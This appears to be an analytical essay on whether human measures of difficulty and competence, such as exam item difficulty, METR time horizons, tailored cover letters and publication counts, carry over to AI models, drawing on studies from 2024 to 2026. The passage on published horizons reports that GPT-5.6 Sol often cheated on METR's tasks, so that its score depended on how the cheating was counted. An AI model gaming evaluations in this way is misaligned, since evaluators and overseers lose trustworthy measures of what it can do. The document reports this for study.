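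EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether the system would improve outcomes for real patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. The system got its information from case records, whereas the people in Bean's trial forgot symptoms and ignored good advice. Physicians in ordinary practice can also ask a colleague or refer a difficult patient to a specialist.

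Other models may not share this ability. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a 2025 test in which 21 general-purpose models received 29 standard cases in stages and often failed in the diagnostic process. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that models do well on multiple-choice questions from specialist exams but less well at complex medical reasoning. Microsoft's result is therefore good evidence about MAI-DxO but weaker evidence about other models with similar exam scores.

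### Whether the same questions are hard

A total score doesn't show which questions a test-taker got right. A person who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too, so examiners can infer a good deal from correct answers to the hard ones. The same inference works for AI models only if roughly the same questions are hard for them.

Li and colleagues tested this with 4,183 questions whose difficulty for real students was known. The questions came from the USMLE, a set of Cambridge tests of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT. More than 300 medical students had answered each USMLE question. The 21 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

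The researchers measured difficulty for the models in two ways. First they showed each model a question with its correct answer and had it estimate how hard students would find it. Then they removed the answer and had the model solve the question itself. To turn the models' right and wrong answers into difficulties, they used the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

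P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the language model's ability, and β (beta) is the question's difficulty.

Both kinds of difficulty had only a weak rank correlation with difficulty for students. A rank correlation compares only the order of the questions, and would be 1 if the order from easiest to hardest were the same for the models and the students.

| Exam | Questions | Difficulty as models estimate it | Difficulty as models experience it |
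|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Li and colleagues say that experienced difficulties match students' difficulties even less well than the estimates do, but the average correlations are practically the same. The figures for estimates average individual models' correlations, while those for experience come from all 21 models' answers together. Comparing groups with groups gives the claim more support. When the researchers combined the best models' estimates for SAT mathematics, the correlation rose as high as 0.66, compared with 0.39 for experienced difficulty. This comparison somewhat favors the estimates, because the researchers picked models already known to estimate well.

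A poor difficulty estimate shows that a model is bad at predicting what students will struggle with, which matters to someone who wants it to write an exam, but it doesn't show which questions the model itself will get wrong. The models' estimates were barely related to their own mistakes. Given a question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

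### When models answer nearly everything correctly

The correlations for experienced difficulty may also be low because few of the questions were hard for the models. The share of questions that at least 90% of the models solved was 76% for the medical questions, 36% for the Cambridge questions, 46% for SAT reading and 55% for SAT mathematics.

In the Rasch model, a question's difficulty depends only on how many test-takers get it right. For 76% of the medical questions, 19, 20 or 21 of the 21 models answered correctly. These questions therefore share three difficulty values, and a difference between two of these values may come from a chance error by one model. But students found some of these questions much harder than others.

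This ceiling cannot be the only reason for the low correlation on the medical questions. If the 24% of questions that were not so easy for the models had been exactly the 24% that students found hardest, the rank correlation would have been about 0.74, even with no other information about how difficult the models found each question. The actual correlation was 0.13, so the models' few mistakes were spread across questions that students found easy as well as ones they found hard.

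The same pattern appears in the third of the questions that students found hardest, which tended to be harder for models too in mathematics, but hardly so in medicine. In the medical exam, 70% of these questions were solved by at least 90% of the models, compared with 76% of all questions. In SAT mathematics, the shares were 32% and 55%.

A likely reason is that the two exams are hard for people in different ways. Many medical questions are hard because they require a fact that few students remember, and a model trained on a vast amount of text is likely to know it. Hard mathematics questions often require more steps, which make mistakes more likely for models too. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doing so would require sorting the questions by what makes them hard.

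Stronger models tend to underestimate how hard students find exam questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had several models label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% correctly. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) also found that models underestimated difficulty on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam, although the best models ranked the questions by difficulty with moderate accuracy.

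In Li's study, telling a model to act like a weak student did not help much, usually changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had much more success with 631 American school mathematics questions. They made each model play a class of pupils with different names and skill levels, and counted how many of these simulated pupils answered each question correctly. The correlations with real pupils' success rates reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school years studied.

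The Gemma models made the best predictions, although they were weaker at mathematics than some of the others. The largest of them answered 83% of the questions correctly when it was not imitating a pupil, compared with 93% for the best models. This supports the view that scores near the maximum hide some of the agreement between models and people, because a model that makes more mistakes gives researchers more information about which questions are hard. But the researchers had told the models to imitate pupils, so the result does not show that a model's ordinary mistakes fall on the questions that people find hard.

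Models can also fail on questions that people find easy. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but they were not fully reliable at any level of difficulty. Larger and more refined models improved mainly on the hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones.

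Such failures were rare in Li's data. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, between 0% and 1.3% were failed by most of the models, depending on the exam. This figure leaves out questions that fewer models failed, so each model may still make mistakes on different easy questions. A model that fails a random 2% of easy questions has only about a 13% chance of getting a hundred of them all right, however many hard questions it can solve.

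## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty for AI

Different exam questions are hard for students and for models, which casts doubt on any measure of difficulty based on people. One such measure, used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, now shapes much of the debate about AI progress. METR grades a task by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out how long a task each model can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting the resulting chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

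*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that measuring difficulty by human working time puts very different kinds of tasks on a common scale. Most people also find hours of work easier to understand than a benchmark score of 71%.

### What an hour of work contains

The time a programmer spends on a task includes thinking, reading, typing, searching for information and waiting for tests to run. For long tasks, it also includes rest. The table shows two invented tasks that each take a person two hours.

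| Minutes spent | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 60 | 20 |
| Typing | 30 | 5 |
| Waiting for tests | 20 | 10 |
| Working out what to do | 10 | 85 |

Task A would probably be much easier for a model, which can read a long manual and write the code in a fraction of the time a person needs. Waiting for the tests may take a model as long as it takes a person, but it isn't difficult for either. The two tasks still count as equally hard because they take a person the same total time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agents look up fewer things and often write code in one go, where people revise it repeatedly.

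METR requires a task to be a connected piece of work, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. This rule keeps stamina alone from counting as difficulty, but a connected task can still include hours of reading and typing.

Length should still matter to machines, because longer tasks, like hard mathematics questions, usually have more steps at which to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* expresses this as a simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person:

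P = 0.5^(t/h)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and h is the human time at which that chance is 50%. If h is one hour, the agent completes 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Human time serves here as a rough count of steps, regardless of how much thought each step takes. The model fails if the agent is far more likely to make a fatal error in some minutes than in others, as it probably would be in the two invented tasks.

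### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first hires people to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A program can check whether they succeeded.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people took 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean would be 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

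Next, the agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = σ(k × ln(h/t))

Here σ is the same function as in process overlap theory, ln is the natural logarithm, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent attempts 25 tasks six times each, with five tasks at each of five lengths. That gives 30 attempts at each length. The numbers in this table are invented.

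| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 40% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 17% | 20% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 60 minutes and k = 1, so the agent's time horizon is one hour. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

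In METR's results, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The agents therefore fail on short tasks somewhat more often than the constant-risk model predicts.

### Published horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon at the time, about one hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged the task set in a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. The table shows how horizons have grown.

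| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or over 270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the Opus 4.6 figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set contained few tasks long enough to test such a model, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on it are unreliable.

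GPT-5.6 Sol has two time horizon figures because it often cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The human experts METR hires could cheat too, but assessing their ability had not required choosing between two scores that differed by a factor of 24.

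In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That fits the table, where the step from GPT-5 to a 40-hour week is about four doublings in 15 months. Faisal adds that the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive, so the longest horizons are based on guesses about how long people would take.

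METR warns against several common misreadings of these numbers. A time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work by itself, and the agent usually finishes in less time than the horizon. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

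The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so METR's two-hour tasks are ones a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would often need much less time. The people being timed therefore spend part of those two hours learning unfamiliar material, which a model can usually read very quickly.

### How well human time predicts success

In the original 2025 results, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates across the whole set of tasks. However, the tasks ranged from a few seconds to many hours, and a wide range strengthens a correlation, as pooling age groups did for reaction time and intelligence. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a ten-second task from a ten-hour one.

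The relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI is much weaker over some shorter ranges. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. They conclude that it is much easier for a model to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An apparent burst of progress in the shorter range could therefore be partly a result of using human time as the scale.

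Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its time horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate of roughly 50% therefore described most individual tasks poorly. Human working time can't explain much of the difference between the tasks it always completes and those it never does.

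Some of this variation comes from how clearly a task defines success. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which can pass code that is unfit to use.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a clearer example from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is much harder when the result is a matter of judgement. The gap is narrowing, though. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the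 design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

How well human working time predicts difficulty for AI also depends on the type of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but which has been hard for models, and tasks that AI does quickly but would take people an extremely long time.

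The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than it looks from the successful attempts alone. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28.

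The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR tended to hire more skilled people for the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

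### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained exercises, so it is useful to compare them with work that people need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks completed without human help.

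| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks had lower success rates in both months, as METR's method assumes. Success rates have improved since March, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, success rates would have risen even with the same models.

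Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving finished models to users. These rates cover a different period from the 46%, and EconoTimes does not limit them to tasks of two to four hours. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, which could explain some of the gap.

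A rough calculation suggests that task length alone is unlikely to explain the gap between monitoring and serving code. Moving from the shorter band to the longer one doubles the human time. This halved the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) in March and reduced them by about 37% in October. The odds for monitoring were about 11 times those for serving code. If length alone caused that gap, serving tasks would have to take people about 11 times as long as monitoring tasks at March's rate, or about 40 times as long at October's. This assumes that the same pattern holds outside the two bands, but differences that large seem implausible.

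The nature of the work offers a better explanation. Monitoring a training run can occupy a person for hours largely because the run takes hours and the person has to stay alert in case something goes wrong. Attention and patience are human bottlenecks that hardly limit a program. Serving code has to work quickly and correctly with a large existing system, so more of the person's time probably goes into problems that are also hard for a model. OpenAI's figures don't test this directly. A direct test would require recording how people divide their time on each task and checking whether the hours spent thinking predict an agent's success better than total hours do.

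Human working time is a useful measure of average difficulty for AI when the tasks are of similar kinds and cover a large range of lengths. Individual tasks vary widely around that average, so human time is a poor guide to whether a model can do one particular task, and it is even worse for comparing different kinds of work. A manager deciding whether to delegate a three-hour job would learn more from knowing that it is a monitoring job than from knowing its length.

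Because of this spread, a single headline figure is easy to misread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because a system can complete some long tasks while failing many shorter ones.

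### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 80% time horizons from internal data at OpenAI and Google and compares them with the horizons METR's chart would imply for the same models. The chart's horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Faisal gives Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the chart would imply roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

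The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is doubtful. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and instead converted their scores on a general capability index into horizons. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for instance because the instructions leave out something essential. If 15% of the tasks in the invented example were impossible, the agent would need to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 15 minutes to less than four. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known way to succeed, so few of them should be impossible.

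Even so, employers have to deal with impossible tasks as part of ordinary work. METR's time horizon is better evidence of what a model can do with a well-defined problem, while OpenAI's rates are closer to what its researchers experience. Neither measure necessarily applies to a hospital or a law firm.

Human time can also mislead when people use it to measure how much work AI does. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights each task by the time it would take a person. If a project took eight hours of monitoring and two hours of difficult design, a model that led only the monitoring would be credited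 with 80% of the work. That figure would accurately measure the human hours saved, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could do the design.

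## Polished writing and high output as signs of competence

Readers treat good prose and high output as signs of ability, or at least of effort, because both take people a long time to produce. A letter that answers a job advertisement point by point takes much longer to write than a form letter, and a long list of research papers can take ten years. A language model can now write the letter in seconds, but this doesn't make the sender any more capable.

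The spread of these models is a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor and lets them observe the effect on others. AlphaStar differed from its opponents in many ways besides speed, but here the bottleneck disappears for the same kind of people in the same market, so researchers can compare how well an indicator predicts skill before and after. The experiment is imperfect because a programmer who has a model write the job application can also have it write the code.

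### When a signal separates people

A tailored letter is a costly signal, like needless clicking in StarCraft. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals are informative, with education as his main example. Cost alone is not enough. The signal has to cost less able people more, and the benefit of sending it has to lie between the two costs:

c_A < b < c_L

Here c_A is the cost to an able person, c_L the cost to a less able one, and b the benefit. Suppose a tailored letter raises a programmer's expected earnings by $20. An able programmer quickly sees what the job involves and spends $10 worth of time on the letter, while a weaker one would need $30 worth. Only the able programmer finds the letter worth writing, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if they don't care about prose.

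If a writing tool cuts both costs by 90%, to $1 and $3, everyone sends a tailored letter and employers learn nothing from it. Halving the costs, to $5 and $15, would be enough to have the same effect, even though the letter would still cost the weaker programmer three times as much.

### Applications on Freelancer.com

Employers on Freelancer.com post one-off jobs, such as designing a website, and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's market for coding jobs. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

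Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal more closely to the job by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting it as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals generally reflected more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay extra for workers who tailored their proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

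Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers could compare little except prices. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were no worse off overall, because lower prices made up for hiring weaker workers.

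Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability in the earlier market. At that correlation, if you compare two workers, the one with the more tailored proposal is more able about 69% of the time. Everything else employers could see about a worker, such as reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, which corresponds to choosing the more able worker about 56% of the time. Nobody tested the workers' coding, though. The researchers inferred ability from workers' prices and effort, so these figures depend on the assumption that workers behaved roughly as Spence described.

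Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, relied less on theory. They studied the same site's AI writing tool. The site launched it without warning on 19 April 2023 for workers on its more expensive membership plans, and employers could not see who had access. The data covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it.

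Cui and colleagues compared the change in tailoring between workers with and without access, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. This measure is crude, since copying phrases from the post would score well, but it did predict employers' interest before the launch. GPT-4 was released five weeks before the launch, so they had to assume that its effect had levelled off by then.

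Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, which narrowed the differences between workers. Access also seemed to make employers 5.2% more likely to reply, but this result did not hold in every analysis.

The correlation between tailoring and employers' replies fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Workers who still wrote careful letters themselves therefore benefited less from doing so. The drop was larger among experienced employers, who may have noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

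Employers turned to the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past reviews, and its correlation with replies rose by 22%. Years of reviews are hard to fake with a language model, but even able newcomers have none. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation is also a poor guide to the ability that the proposals used to reveal.

Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in how many workers employers hired, what they paid or how many jobs workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, because the simulation removed the signal entirely, while the tool wrote only 17% of the letters on the real site. If weaker workers had been winning many more jobs, completion rates should have fallen, unless language models were also helping them do the work. The study covers only the first five months, so slower effects could have appeared later.

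Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change, but the better writers spent longer editing. Workers were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get a job offer when they spent one standard deviation longer editing than they usually did. That increase is small in absolute terms, but it equals about two thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have led to the offers.

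### Complex prose in scientific papers

Researchers' careers depend heavily on how much they publish, and writing takes up much of their time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

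To detect the use of language models, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023. They compared word frequencies in the two versions, then looked for the model's pattern in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed the pattern. The table gives the increase in adopters' monthly output relative to similar non-adopters. The researchers guessed authors' language backgrounds from their names and institutions.

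| Collection | All adopters | Caucasian names, English-speaking countries | Asian names, institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 40.0% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 46.2% | 88.9% |

The gains were larger for the group more likely to be writing in a second language. We would expect this if writing had been a bottleneck, since removing it should most help the people who found writing hardest. For these researchers, a short publication list had partly reflected the difficulty of writing in English.

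The size of the increase is less certain, because an author who posts more papers has more chances to trigger the detector. If it wrongly flagged 5% of unassisted papers, someone with one paper would have a 5% chance of counting as an adopter, and someone with ten about 40%. Some authors may also have adopted a model because they were about to write several papers. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove cause and effect, though the increase also appeared with other detection methods and thresholds.

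They also examined whether complex writing was still a sign of good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, which is lower for harder text:

F = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a Flesch Reading Ease score of about 43, while text with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12. The formula gives higher scores to shorter words and sentences, even if the text makes no sense, so the study measures how complex prose is, which is not quite the same as how good it is.

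The team measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers with them. Many good preprints from 2024 would not have had time to reach a journal by June, but the same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference.

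Spence's theory explains why the positive relationship would disappear, but not why it would become negative. The reversal may come from the detector, which probably missed authors who edited the model's text heavily, so the assisted group would contain many who had hardly edited it. If the most complex abstracts were the least edited, and authors who edit carelessly also tend to do careless research, complexity would predict rejection even if the model had not made anyone's research worse.

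Publication and review scores also reflect only reviewers' opinions, and some reviewers may mark a paper down because it sounds machine-written. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But reviewers gave these papers lower scores, so the language did not generally mislead people who read them closely. Editors and busy readers lose more, because they can no longer use the prose to decide which papers to read closely. The team expects they may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reviews. That would cancel some of the benefit of AI to researchers who write in a second language.

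### Five papers and a video

The models in that study mostly helped with wording. By 2026, AI could also produce the results, and theoretical computer scientists had to decide what a paper still showed about its authors. The committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee worried that such authors wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own work at the conference.

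STOC was also concerned about the volume of submissions. It had received about 800 in each of the two previous years, but ICLR, a much larger conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year. For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public and ended anonymous review. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantial use and all listed authors to be human.

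Authors also have to submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. In Spence's terms, the video replaces a signal that has become easy to produce with one that still takes more effort for people who don't understand the paper, since they have to learn a proof before they can explain it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to have AI prepare the slides but require a person to give the talk and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This is in some tension with the committee's statement that it is still mainly evaluating the paper.

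The video is an imperfect test. According to *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, it is likely to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but it could disadvantage authors whose first language isn't English and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. A talk tests fluency in English as well as understanding, so requiring one partly restores the language barrier that AI had lowered. An author could also study an AI-generated proof until they can explain it well. The video would then show that they understand the proof, but not that they could have found it.

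Despite a limit of five papers per author, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as the year before and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought reasonable to expect. Such a limit restrains only the most prolific authors. If a thousand people who used to submit one paper each now submit two, their total doubles and nobody reaches the limit. There might have been even more submissions without it, and the committee describes all its new rules as experiments.

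Hiring committees face the same problem with candidates' publication lists. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing more thoroughly how well the candidate understands these works, for example in a blackboard talk. The cut-off date implies that the group still regards a long list of older papers as informative.

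Limiting the number of papers would not be enough, because a candidate could submit three excellent papers that are mostly the work of AI. Committees would have to rely mainly on the test of understanding. Fortnow doubts that AI disclosures or recommendation letters, though easier to use, could replace it, because authors will word their disclosures carefully once committees use them to judge candidates, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated too.

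Another reason to stop counting papers is that researchers were already gaming the count to some extent before AI made papers easier to produce. Fortnow describes young researchers dividing their work into the smallest publishable pieces long before AI could help, and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that many European employers already ask applicants for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch research funders similarly judge applicants on a few publications.

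### Solved problems and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader version of this argument in a declaration. Tao, one of the signatories, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that it came a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems.

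The medalists accept that AI can solve such problems but object that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they almost always had to develop new ideas and methods, which others then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that mathematics had gained insight. If AI companies produce solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching rise in understanding. The declaration adds that mathematicians give students problems partly to develop their skills, a purpose that is lost if a machine supplies the answer.

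This argument concerns what a whole field learns, as well as the skill of individual authors. Gowers is a Fields medalist who declined to sign the letter, but his *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) gives an example that supports the argument. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but he understood that topic much better when he later met it at school. Gowers disagrees with the ranking of aims. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either group is wrong. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

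Other critics think a solution deserves celebration whoever finds it. The economist Gans (2026) points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians themselves offered million-dollar prizes for solutions to seven famous problems and never excluded computers. He also notes that nobody wrote such a letter when Grigori Perelman solved one of them alone. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Perelman understood his own proof and, with only one solution in a decade, others had plenty of time to study it.

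Two more replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so machine-made proofs that a computer has verified give them more tools. DeepMind builds such systems, but his argument doesn't depend on that. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters most, but thinks it strange to blame machines for producing output when universities have rewarded output for decades.

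These replies are strongest where the output is useful in itself. A theorem remains true, and an engineer or another mathematician can still use it, even if its author cannot explain it and a hiring committee rejects the author for lack of understanding. A tailored cover letter, by contrast, exists largely to help an employer choose, so it loses most of its value when it stops being informative.

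Signs of competence matter more when work is hard to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the author's competence. Most of the preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied offer no such check, and repeating a biology experiment may take months. Readers of such papers have to rely partly on signs that the authors were careful. When those signs become easy to fake, even a sound paper is less useful, because readers have more trouble distinguishing it from unsound ones.
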